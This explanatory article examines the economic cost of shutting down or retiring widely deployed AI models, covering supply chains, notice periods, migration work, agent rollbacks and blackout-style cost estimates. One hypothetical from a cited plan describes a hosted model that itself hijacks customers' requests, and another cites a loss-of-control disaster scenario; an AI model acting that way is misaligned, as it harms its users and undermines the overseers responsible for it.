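# The economic cost of shutting down or recalling a widely deployed AI system

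## What does it mean to shut down or recall an AI system?

Shutting down or recalling an AI system means taking a model out of use after people and businesses have come to rely on it. A developer may do this because a court or regulator demands it, because the model has a fault or criminals have found a way to misuse it, or because the developer needs its computers for a newer one. *Removal* here means any such action, whether it lasts an hour or is permanent.

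Suppose a developer finds that one of its models sometimes drops a decimal point when summarising a long document. A bank uses the model to process loan applications. A hospital software company uses it to turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes that include doses. A car maker has installed a small copy in its vehicles to answer drivers' questions about tyre pressure and warning lights. The developer can cut off the bank within minutes. It has no contract with the hospitals and may not know their names, and the copies in the cars will keep making the mistake until the car maker replaces them. Meanwhile, the bank still has to assess loans and the hospitals still have to write notes.

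### Models, weights and interfaces

A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets these numbers through training, which means running the program on huge quantities of text or images and adjusting the numbers until the output is good enough. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and the right hardware can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it.

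Those requests go through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets a reply. The bank's software sends the loan application, an instruction and the name of the model to use; the developer's computers run the model and return a summary. A model that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers is a *hosted model*, and whoever runs it can remove it by refusing requests. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the public schedule for the company's Claude models, requests to a retired model fail, and the company's own API returns a "not found" error. Customers cannot keep the old version themselves. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary software library, which programmers can keep at an old version for as long as they like.

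A developer cannot fully shut down an *open-weight model*, because anyone can download the weights. If the developer takes down the official copy, thousands of others will keep running. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for how developers should respond when a model in use turns out to be dangerous, leaves out open models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". The same problem arises if a model's weights are stolen. The model in the cars is an intermediate case, because the developer doesn't control the copies but the car maker can still reach them.

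Any of these can also be an *embedded model*, which means that other software, machines or working routines depend on it.

### The chain from developer to end user

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI industry as a network of organisations. One organisation is upstream of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is downstream. Chip makers are furthest upstream, followed by cloud companies, model developers, firms that build applications, and finally the businesses and people who use them. In one of the paper's examples, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accesses OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. An end user can access a model directly from its developer or through other firms, and one company can hold several positions in the chain at once (*On Regulating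 Downstream AI Developers*, 2025).

The firms in the middle often fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data, before they sell it on. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a firm that fine-tunes a general model on hospital data to make a tool for summarising visits to the doctor. In the arrangement that *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes, the developer provides both the base model and the computers for fine-tuning. A firm in that position cannot take its customised version elsewhere when the base model is withdrawn. As Kim notes, the fine-tuned version cannot be carried over to a new base model, so the firm has to produce it again. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how developers can also lock customers in commercially by bundling a model with programming tools and deployment software.

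Each company in the supply chain also sets its own retirement dates. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, but its dates apply only to the platforms it operates itself. Amazon sets the dates for its Bedrock service, and Google sets them for the version of Claude that it manages. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers other firms' models, gives a standard notice period of 14 days in its *Model Support Policy*. Make sells software that automates office tasks, and its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers that any workflow still using either of two Claude models would fail after that date. Those customers had to act on a decision by Anthropic, which was not their supplier.

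Removing one provider's AI system could affect hundreds of organisations. Cen and colleagues extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, the latest from October 2026. Counting only supply relationships, they found 924 organisations within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 within two steps downstream of OpenAI. Across all established ties between companies, the best-connected tenth of companies accounted for about 80% of the links. These figures are rough because the search started from 36 large model providers and found the most links around them, and because it excludes private contracts. The links also don't measure how much work would stop if a relationship ended.

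A failure that spreads from one service to others that depend on it is a *cascade*. During an outage that hit several AI services at once in September 2026, insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini*, a Greek news report, attributed the failure of the programming tool Cursor to its dependence on the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic. Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* quoted Cursor, which reported degraded service in its Grok models and some of its automated agents. Neither outlet had a confirmed cause. The Greek report also suggested a problem in shared internet infrastructure, in which case Cursor may have failed at the same time as its suppliers but not because of them.

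### Suspension, rollback, recall and retirement

A *suspension* is a removal that the developer intends to reverse, so the developer keeps the model ready to return. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attackers find ways to extract instructions for creating an airborne disease from a hosted model faster than the company can patch its filters. The company cuts off every customer, trains new defences, tests them and restores the service. A suspension can become permanent if the repair fails.

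A *rollback* replaces the faulty version with an earlier one that worked. If last spring's version of the model never lost a decimal point, the developer can send the bank's requests there, and the bank may not have to change its software. The older version must still be available and free of the fault. O'Brien and colleagues consider cases where a developer cannot tell whether going back would help and has to withdraw the earlier versions too.

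In a *recall*, a company takes back or disables a product that users already have, though legal definitions vary. The car maker would do this through an over-the-air update, which changes a vehicle's software over a network, or by asking owners to visit a workshop.

*Retirement* is the routine case, in which the developer announces the removal in advance, usually because a newer model is taking over. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Sonnet 4.5 was one of several Claude models to leave service that year. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

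### Measures short of a shutdown

A developer that discovers a fault has options between doing nothing and switching everything off. O'Brien and colleagues call the whole range *deployment corrections* and sort it into five categories.

| Correction | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | Likely effect on a customer who did nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people or groups; admit only an approved list | None, provided the customer keeps access |
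| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, end users or applications | Slower work; the software still runs |
| Limits on features | Filter outputs; shorten the text a model can handle; stop fine-tuning | Some functions fail and others carry on |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications; cut the model off from other software | Whole applications may have to stop |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market; cut the power; delete it; bar its return until an independent review | Every application needs something else to do its work |

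O'Brien and colleagues present these as tools to combine and don't estimate their costs. Still, tools further down the list tend to cost more, because each usually affects more blameless customers and leaves less of their software working. A developer that blocks a few criminals loses a few subscriptions. In another of the hypothetical cases, a company brings back an hourly cap on prompts after a political group uses its model to destabilise a small country. It exempts approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, and lifts the cap several months later. Until then, other customers can keep working, but more slowly.

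O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to be more likely than a targeted limit to break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors. They think it could also cause large economic losses or deaths in some industries. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, also warn that a careless shutdown could badly disrupt the services that depend on a model. They list reducing this disruption as an unsolved technical problem.

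This order has exceptions. Shortening the text a model can handle only limits features, yet every prompt above the new length stops working. A ban on high-stakes uses may affect few customers, but the hospitals in the example would be among them. A shutdown can also be cheap if it comes early. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica within three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough to gain many dependents.

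### Stopping and recovering

*Recovery time* is the time from the decision to remove a model until the people who relied on it are working normally again. It can be far longer than the time the developer needs to stop the model from answering requests.

An example from O'Brien and colleagues shows that shutting down a model can be quicker than restoring service, though they don't draw this lesson themselves. In their third hypothetical case, a hosted model starts returning answers unrelated to users' questions at about one in the morning. By five, the security team has concluded that someone or something is hijacking customers' requests, and it shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive to wake up. The company then learns that the model itself was responsible. It decides not to replace the model with an earlier one until it has checked whether earlier models could behave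 the same way, and customers have no date for recovery.

What happens between shutdown and recovery depends on the *fallback*, which is whatever does the model's work in the meantime: another model, older software or people. A hospital can return to typing its notes by hand on the first afternoon, but if its doctors see fewer patients as a result, it has not recovered. Moving permanently to another model has a *switching cost*, a one-off expense that includes testing the new model and retraining staff.

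The best measurement of the gap comes from Kim, who searched the public code-sharing site GitHub for changes in which programmers moved their software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Kim matched 3,933 changes to models that had been shut down by the time of the study. Two coders checked a sample of 300, and after correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after shutdown. Of the changes made after shutdown, only 9% came within a week and 55% within three months.

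The coders classed 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs to software in use, and another 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown. Roughly a third of all moves were therefore repairs to something that had stopped working, so the 39 days should not be read as broken service. Some of the other projects were probably idle. But Kim could not count projects that never moved, and the retirements were announced, mostly with a successor ready. In an emergency removal, customers would have no notice and perhaps no successor. Open-source projects are also a poor guide to banks and hospitals, which have more people to make repairs and more rules to satisfy before they can use the repaired software.

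Customers can also recover from a retirement before the model stops. If they move during the notice period, the shutdown itself does not affect them. Some users did not notice the shutdown because their software hid the error, which Kim's coders found in about 8% of the genuine moves. For example, one application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

Even a working replacement may not complete the recovery. Long-time users of a model develop habits and expectations that may not carry over to a substitute with the same functions, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). In the example of the lost decimal point, a rollback might have the bank working normally within a day. The hospitals would not fully recover until their supplier had fine-tuned and tested another model and doctors trusted the notes again. The car maker would not fully recover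 until every vehicle had received the update, and some vehicles may not connect to a network for months.

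## What has to be undone to remove an embedded model?

The operator of a hosted model can switch it off in one step, but removing an embedded model takes longer because its users have written instructions for it, built software around the format of its answers and sometimes let it act for them. They have to rebuild much of this for a replacement, and some of the actions the model has already taken are irreversible.

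How a model reached its users determines who can stop it and what continues without it. One channel in the table is the *agent*, a program in which a model carries out tasks itself. An agent enters other systems with credentials, such as passwords or digital keys.

| Channel | Who can stop the model | How fast | What keeps running afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | Minutes in an emergency; usually two weeks to six months' notice if planned | Customers' software, whose requests fail or go to another model |
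| Cloud company's resale | The cloud company | Minutes in an emergency; usually 45 days to six months' notice if planned | The same model on other clouds and on the developer's API |
| Business software | The supplier, or a customer who turns the feature off | As soon as either changes the settings | The rest of the product, without its AI functions |
| Agent with credentials | Whoever runs the agent, and whoever issued its credentials | Minutes for the model; longer to find and cancel every credential | Tasks already scheduled, and the effects of past actions |
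| Model stored on a phone or computer | The maker of the device, operating system or app | When each device installs an update | Copies on devices that stay offline or refuse the update |
| Model stored in a vehicle | The car maker | When each vehicle gets an update or visits a workshop | Copies in vehicles that have done neither |
| Downloaded weights | Each person who holds a copy | No common date | Every copy that its holder keeps |

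### Hosted models and cloud resale

Developers publish minimum notice periods for planned retirements. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants such as its coding models, and as little as two weeks for previews. It shortens these periods when safety or compliance concerns require it, so customers cannot count on six months if a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI may also let some developers arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after it shuts down for everyone else.

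Microsoft retires a generally available model 18 months after launch. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months and notifies existing customers at least 60 days before retirement. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives customers six months' notice before retiring most models launched on its Bedrock service since 7 September 2026, and 45 days' notice for the rest, according to its *Model lifecycle* policy. Its policy for older models, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, promises to keep them on Bedrock for at least 12 months after launch.

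Different providers can retire the same version of a model on different dates. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard service on 31 March 2026, but OpenAI scheduled that version to stay on its own API until 14 January 2027. If Microsoft had retired it because of a serious fault, the faulty version would still have been running at OpenAI.

Requests to a retired model usually fail. Microsoft returns a "gone" error, and AWS does not move customers to another model automatically. But Google often reroutes requests. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it had deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, and that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On its separate cloud platform, however, Google says that requests for a retired model typically return an error.

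Rerouting keeps a customer's software supplied with answers, but they come from a model the customer may never have tested, and the price can change. Google said in a notice dated 2 November 2026, reprinted in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, that from 1 December it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charge the newer model's price. Google also listed changes that could break existing software, including the removal of settings that control how varied the answers are. TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators, told readers that their code would keep working after the switch, which may be too optimistic for software that uses those settings.

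When Microsoft retired the two older versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved customers of its standard service to GPT-5.1, but customers who had reserved capacity had to move themselves. Deployments with automatic upgrades turned off stopped working. Microsoft had not offered GPT-5.1 on the standard service before the switch, so standard customers could test it beforehand only through another type of deployment.

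Databricks, a data company that resells other firms' models, temporarily redirects requests to a similar model when a supplier withdraws one on short notice. If the supplier gives two weeks' notice instead of 30 days, the redirect covers the missing two weeks, and then requests fail. Databricks does this only if the replacement costs the same and works with existing software. In an emergency there may be no such replacement.

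### Business software, phones and vehicles

When Microsoft retired the older versions of GPT-4o, customers of Kore.ai, which sells software for building business assistants, were in much the same position as Make's customers. In a notice headed *Action Required*, Kore.ai advised them to choose a newer version in their own Microsoft accounts because requests to the older versions could fail.

A phone app can use a model hosted on a server or one stored on the phone. To remove a stored model, the company responsible has to send an update that deletes or replaces the file. A phone that is switched off, has no room for the update or belongs to someone who declines updates will keep the old model. Laptops and cars work the same way. A single product may also combine the two, with a small stored model for simple requests and a hosted one for harder ones, so switching off the server would leave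 the stored model on the device.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't disable it by cutting off access. Anyone who has the file can copy it, rename it, fine-tune it or move it to a machine with no internet access. The developer usually has no list of who has copies and no way to check whether someone who promises to delete one has done so.

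The developer can take down the official copy, warn users about the fault, and ask other websites to remove their copies. Cloud companies that run the model for customers can switch it off, and cautious businesses may delete their copies. None of these steps stops someone who wants to keep the model, and that person may be the reason for removing it.

OpenAI plans to shut down its hosted speech-recognition model, whisper-1, on 26 February 2027. But it published the weights of its Whisper models in 2022, so downloaded copies will keep working after that date.

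Some businesses choose open-weight models for this reason. According to GDELT Project's *AI In Production*, the project, which monitors the world's news, runs all of its own embedding models (models that turn text into numbers for searching) so that no supplier can withdraw them. The one risk it still sees is that the software needed to run a model may go out of support. Old copies may therefore fall out of use over the years, but the developer cannot choose when.

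### Replacing the model behind a customer-service system

Suppose an electricity supplier has built a customer-service assistant on a hosted model. The assistant searches the supplier's documents to answer questions about bills and power cuts. If the developer announces that it will retire the model in 60 days, the supplier has to find a replacement and adapt everything it built around the old model.

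The supplier's programmers have to find every use of the model, and they start by searching their code for its name. In Kim's study of public code, 94% of the changes involved editing the program itself, because programmers had written the model's name directly into it, and 26% involved three or more files that contained the name. The supplier also has to check settings files, scheduled scripts and software bought from others. Anthropic lets customers export a record of their use by model and by access key, which helps find uses that nobody remembers. Kim notes that emailed warnings go to the wrong person when a contractor created the account, and several projects in the study learned of a retirement only when requests failed.

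Software can use a model several times to answer one customer question. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI, gives an example with five uses: checking for safety, deciding what the user wants, rewriting the question for searching, writing the answer and formatting it. Each use has its own *prompt*, the written instructions the software sends to the model, and the supplier has to recheck all five with the new model.

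A supplier choosing a replacement model has to consider more than the quality of its answers. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement at Verint, a company that sells customer-service software. Verint's system handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mainly by helping call-centre staff during conversations with customers. It relied on Claude 3 Haiku, which was close to retirement. Each candidate replacement had to pass an internal review of bias, privacy, licensing and cost before the team could test it. Eleven models passed and many others failed, some because keeping customers' data in the required country would have cost too much.

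A replacement model has to produce output in the format the existing software requires. Verint's software requires XML, which labels the parts of a text so that another program can read them. One label marks cases where the model cannot answer. Casey and colleagues dropped two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they could not produce the format consistently. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same problem until the team added examples of correct output to its prompt. At the electricity supplier, a customer could see a blank screen if the model answered a question about a bill correctly but in the wrong format.

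Prompts written for one model may need to be adapted for the next. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), Ma, Yang and Kästner described how a prompt that worked could lose accuracy after a developer updated the model behind it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time. It later cut this to a couple of weeks by running a fixed set of tests, rewriting only the prompts that failed and repeating until all of them passed.

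Verint had less trouble moving its prompt to a new model. Casey and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite by hand and with two automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original. One of the automatic rewrites gave fewer correct answers on a public set of test questions. They concluded that the old prompt carried over surprisingly well. This may be partly because they had already used the old prompt to eliminate weaker candidate models. They would probably have eliminated a model that needed a very different prompt before trying to write one for it.

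**Testing the answers.** The supplier needs to put the same questions to the old and new models and compare the answers. Verint's team did this with a public test set and a small set of its own. They dropped three of the nine remaining models because they could not be confident that these improved on Claude 3 Haiku. Only one of the three, Amazon's Nova Micro, was clearly worse. Its share of correct answers on Verint's own questions was about 9 percentage points lower. The team dropped a fourth model because it was slow.

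The grading was also unreliable. The team used a language model to mark the answers and compared its marks with human judgements. On Verint's own questions, the best automatic method passed an estimated 38% of the wrong answers, though the sample was small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%. The team allowed for these errors in its comparisons, but a company that trusted the automatic marks could approve a replacement that gives its customers wrong answers.

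A supplier that stored its prompts and tests with OpenAI would also have had to move them, because OpenAI scheduled its store of reusable prompts and its testing service to close on 30 November 2026. OpenAI told customers to move the prompts into their own code and the tests to another tool.

**Rebuilding fine-tuned versions.** If the supplier has fine-tuned the model to imitate its best staff, it loses that version too. OpenAI planned to retire fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o along with GPT-4o itself on 14 January 2027. It was also winding down its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers could not start new training jobs there from 6 January. The supplier would have to start retraining there before then, find another provider or use a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. Customers who had fine-tuned the same version of GPT-4o through Microsoft could use it until October 2027, according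 to Microsoft's schedule as of May 2026.

**Rebuilding the search index.** The assistant finds the right document by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An embedding model converts every document in advance to build the search index. When a customer asks a question, the same model converts the question, and the software looks for the documents with the closest numbers. A different model's numbers usually can't be compared with the old ones, so a supplier that replaces the embedding model has to convert every document again.

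An archive has to be reconverted only if the embedding model is withdrawn. The supplier can replace the model that writes the answers without affecting the index. According to the GDELT Project, reconversion may cost a few hundred dollars for a small archive, and would cost $10 million each time for a hypothetical archive of 100 billion items. Google gave users of one embedding model six weeks' notice in December 2025. When it replaced a preview embedding model in November 2026, the new model used compatible numbers, so customers could keep their indexes.

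**Retraining staff.** Call-centre workers learn which questions the assistant answers badly and when to check its work. Eddy (2026) reports in *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price* that companies also have to update their documentation, fault-handling instructions and testing routines. Ashish Nadkarni, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Eddy that many of the largest costs appear in this later work. The article gives no figures for these costs, and most companies probably don't record them separately.

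Verint's own process left it with five acceptable models. It chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work because that model was available in every region, but Qwen3-32B could not process files, so Verint used Nova 2 Lite where customers needed that. Verint would therefore have to maintain two models instead of one. Casey and colleagues expected the new system to be faster, cheaper and at least as good as the old one. A forced replacement can therefore leave a company better off, at least when it has had time to compare the candidates. Verint replaces each model it depends on about once a year, and more than a dozen of its products use these models.

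### Measurements of what breaks

Kim's study covers far more migrations than Verint's, but in less detail. It measures the size of each change in lines of code, which is a rough guide to the work involved.

| What the application does | Changes studied | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the answers | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 506 | 5 | 63 |
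| Searches documents with embeddings | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Among the migrations that Kim's coders confirmed by hand, simple applications still needed only about 7 added lines, while the medians for the three more complex types ranged from 224 to 411. These results seem to support the gap between simple and complex applications, but not the figure of 693 lines.

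Many replacements also required more than changing the model's name. Some new models rejected a setting that the old one had accepted, such as a limit on answer length, and about 7.5% of the changes mentioned such adjustments. Only 4.5% mentioned a set of tests, so most programmers in the study may not have noticed if the new model answered less accurately. Kim's method could not detect this either.

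Breakage was most common after Anthropic's retirements. Among genuine moves after a shutdown, the coders found a reported breakdown in 63% of moves away from Anthropic's models, 29% for Google's and 19% for OpenAI's. Anthropic had also given the shortest notice, usually about two months. In the week after three of its shutdowns, programmers made 25 times as many repairs as in a typical week before. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, only about 14% of moves came after the deadline.

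Longer notice probably helps, but the comparison has weaknesses. Moving off the Assistants API meant rewriting software, which may have pushed people to plan ahead whatever the deadline. OpenAI also gave six months' notice for an early version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, and 97% of moves off that model still came late. Across the 13 retirements that Kim compared, the link between notice and late moves was moderate and could be due to chance. Google publishes only the earliest possible shutdown dates. After it postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash by two months, programmers moved away at much the same slow pace before and after the actual date.

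Most projects stayed with the company that had retired their model. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model were to a different provider, and projects whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest. That makes sense in a planned retirement, where the developer recommends a successor that accepts similar requests. If the developer had to withdraw all its models at once, these projects would face a larger change than almost any Kim measured.

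### Why an older model cannot reverse an agent's actions

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent as a combination of a model, prompts, stored memory, tools, the software that coordinates them and the limits on what it may do. A rollback can restore these parts, but Lonkar notes that it cannot undo irreversible actions outside the agent. Lonkar has not tested the proposed system on a working agent, but the point about rollback doesn't depend on such a test, because the effects of an action are stored in systems that the rollback does not touch.

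Suppose the electricity supplier lets its assistant issue refunds, change tariffs and email customers. On Monday, a faulty new version moves 400 households to the wrong tariff, refunds some of them and emails all of them to explain. On Wednesday, the supplier notices and restores the previous version. The older model will handle the next request correctly, but customers already have the refunds and emails. The billing system may also have calculated Tuesday's bills at the wrong tariff.

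Staff now have to repair each effect separately. They could restore Sunday's copy of the customer database, but that would also erase two days of genuine payments and changes of address. To correct the accounts one by one, they need a record of what the agent did and which version was running at the time. They need help from the customer or the bank to recover a refund. They can send a second email to correct the first, but some customers will already have acted on it.

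The supplier also has to stop anything the agent has started. A payment scheduled for Friday will still go out unless someone cancels it, because the bank's software can send it without the model. The agent's credentials remain valid until their issuer revokes them. If another program uses the same credentials, revoking them will stop that program too.

A replacement agent may also need new connections to the supplier's systems. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent and gave users until 5 October to stop using the old one. For customers who ran the agent's tools on their own machines, Google renamed several commands and changed how the agent edits files. These customers had to update their software to accept the new commands before the new version could do the old one's work.

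The agent's memory needs checking too. If the faulty version saved a note that the 400 households belong on the new tariff, the restored model could read the note and repeat the change.

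## How is the cost of a removal calculated?

The cost of a removal depends on how much worse off people are without the model, how many of them there are and how long they go without it. It also includes what they spend on moving to something else, and any damage to people who never used the model themselves:

> cost = (value of the model − value of the fallback, per user and day) × users × days + switching costs + losses from cascades

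This equation is true by definition, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Suppose the electricity supplier's assistant does work worth $5,000 a day. Without it, the fallback is staff working overtime, who can do $3,500 worth a day after subtracting their overtime pay, so the supplier loses $1,500 a day. If recovery takes 20 days and switching costs are $40,000, the removal costs the supplier $70,000. An analyst who left out the fallback would get $140,000.

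The number of days is the recovery time. Users differ, from a hospital that loses its notes to a student who loses help with an essay, so a careful estimate adds up separate losses for each group instead of using one average for everyone.

The daily loss can also change as the removal goes on. Some work can be postponed for a few days with little loss, such as answering a customer's question about a bill, but postponed work piles up. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims a day and can process 120. If it stops for one day, it needs five more days to clear the backlog, and its customers wait a combined 300 days. If it stops for two days, it needs ten more days to clear the backlog, and the combined wait is 1,200 days, four times as long. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026), which models what a company loses when it has to withdraw a piece of software, uses this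 effect to explain why losses can grow faster than the length of an interruption.

Surveys of computer downtime are hard to use for estimating the cost of a removal. In a 2024 survey by the research firm ITIC, more than 90% of medium-sized and large companies put the cost of an hour's downtime above $300,000. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* points out that such surveys don't connect a loss to the withdrawal of a particular component. This matters because losing a payment system affects a company very differently from losing meeting summaries.

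### Why the vendor's lost revenue is a poor measure

A vendor's revenue is easier to find than its customers' losses, but it only measures what customers paid. Many users pay nothing, and those who pay usually value the system at more than its price, or they wouldn't buy it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated how much consumers value generative AI. They offered each of about 1,900 American users a random amount, from $1 to $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted each amount, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50, though half would accept about $11 or less. Across 115 million American users, the average comes to $172 billion a year. The leading vendors' worldwide consumer revenue was an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025.

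The survey asked hypothetical questions, and people may not act as they say they would. Its estimate could also be too low, because about 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation caps each person's value at that amount. In addition, the loss over a year could be more than twelve times the loss over a month.

The bigger problem is that the survey asked people to give up every AI tool at once. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in the compensation that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude wanted. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many consumers could replace one product with another and lose little. The $172 billion therefore far overstates the cost of withdrawing one company's model. Even the vendor's revenue could overstate it, because when customers move to a competitor, the competitor's gain offsets much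 of the vendor's loss.

### How double counting arises

Adding suppliers' lost sales to the customer's extra costs can count the same loss several times. Suppose a developer charges a software company $1 to summarise a hospital appointment, and running the model costs the developer 40 cents. The software company charges the hospital $3, and the summary saves the hospital $10 of typing. If the developer withdraws the model, the hospital loses $7, because it has to pay for the typing but saves the $3 fee. The software company loses $2 and the developer loses 60 cents, so the total loss is $9.60. Adding the lost sales of $3 and $1 to the $10 of typing would give $14.

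Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that people surveyed about how much they would accept to give up a product already allow for the money they would save by not buying it. An analyst can therefore add the vendor's lost profit, but not its whole revenue, to such a figure. The Lab's July 2026 update put the value of generative AI to American consumers at $183 billion a year. The total had risen since March because the number of users grew, while the average value per user fell slightly.

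The total also depends on whose losses count. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that if a country were cut off from advanced models, its companies would become less productive than foreign competitors and lose protection against cyberattacks that AI is making more common. When an order goes to a foreign competitor instead, most of the country's loss is another country's gain, but a successful cyberattack usually leaves the world poorer too. A correct estimate of the cost to one country can therefore be much higher than a correct estimate of the cost to the world.

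### What electricity blackouts can teach

Economists who study electricity have a similar problem, because the price of power is a poor measure of the cost of losing it. They use the *value of lost load*, which is the loss to customers for each unit of electricity they needed and didn't get. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), a survey of customers for the operator of the main Texas grid, put this value at $35,685 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour outage. At an assumed price of $150 per megawatt-hour, customers would lose about 240 times what they would have paid for the power.

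An equivalent for AI would measure the loss per unanswered request, or per dollar of normal spending. The Texas survey shows that such an average could be misleading. The loss per megawatt-hour was $3,964 for households, $22,721 for medium-sized and large businesses, and $666,907 for small businesses. Brattle explains that small businesses lost moderate amounts in each outage but use very little electricity, which makes their loss per unit very high. Similarly, a small clinic that sends a model 40 requests a day could have a much higher loss per request than a marketing company that sends 40,000.

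In the Texas figures, the hourly loss also falls and then rises. For customers who together use a steady one megawatt, the first hour of an outage costs about $35,700, the next seven cost about $6,800 each, and the eight after that cost about $16,700 each. An AI removal might follow a similar pattern if users lose work in progress at first, then find ways to cope, and later fall too far behind, though the turning points would probably come at different hours.

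In *Zero Energy Day*, Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026) measured the effects of a real blackout rather than asking people to imagine one. On 25 February 2025, more than 90% of Chile's population lost power in the middle of the afternoon, and most customers didn't get it back until around midnight. Economic transactions fell by about 35% that day, and nearly half of the lost activity came back over the next four days. Shops selling goods that people could buy later recovered well, while sellers of perishable or urgent goods recovered less. Using card payments, the researchers estimated the value of lost load at $2,170 per megawatt-hour on the day, and at $1,118 after allowing for the recovery.

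Measuring only the first day would therefore have nearly doubled the estimated cost. Both figures are far below the $10,435 that Brattle found for an eight-hour outage. Texas is richer than Chile, and card payments don't record discomfort or other losses that don't affect sales. Estimates of what people lose without AI are likely to vary at least as much depending on the method.

A value measured over hours can't simply be multiplied to cover months. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does this for an imagined AI disaster that leaves Europe and the United States 5–15% short of electricity for three months. It applies a value for outages of 8 to 16 hours and arrives at $2.26 trillion. Over three months, people would buy generators, move work to other hours and give up the least important uses of power, so the loss per unit could be lower. It could also be higher, because some harms appear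 only in long interruptions. For this reason, *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025), by the British network company Electricity North West, starts from the value of lost load and adds further costs. Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, uses a separate tool for widespread, long power cuts.

The method applies to AI better than the numbers do. It measures the user's loss and requires separate estimates for different customers and durations. But most electricity customers can't switch to another grid, while many AI customers can send their requests to another model if its operator has enough computers to serve them. Power also returns unchanged after a blackout, whereas a withdrawn model may never return and its replacement may behave differently, so the cost equation needs a separate term for switching.

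### Hulten's theorem and its limits

The methods above add up losses from the users' side. Economists can also start from the whole economy, using a result published by Charles Hulten in 1978. *Hulten's theorem* says that when the productivity of one sector changes slightly, total output changes by the same percentage multiplied by the sector's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP):

> percentage change in output ≈ (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in the sector's productivity

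If AI services had sales equal to 1% of GDP and became 10% less productive, output would fall by about 0.1%. This is because buyers in an efficient market use an input until one more unit is worth what it costs. The price therefore equals the value of the last unit, and sales are a good guide to the lost output as long as only a few units disappear.

A removal can take away much more than the last few units of a product or service. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares the retailer Walmart with the electricity industry, each of which had sales of about 4% of American GDP. Because their sales were similar, Hulten's theorem implies that an equal shock to either would reduce output by the same amount. Few people would expect that, because shoppers can go to another store but a factory can't run without power.

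Baqaee and Farhi correct the rule by including the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily users can replace one input with others. An elasticity of 1 is the case where Hulten's rule stays accurate even for large changes. Below 1, the input is hard to replace and the rule understates large losses. Above 1, it overstates them. In their simplest example, where workers can't move between sectors, the result is:

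> output after ÷ output before = [λ × A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − λ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

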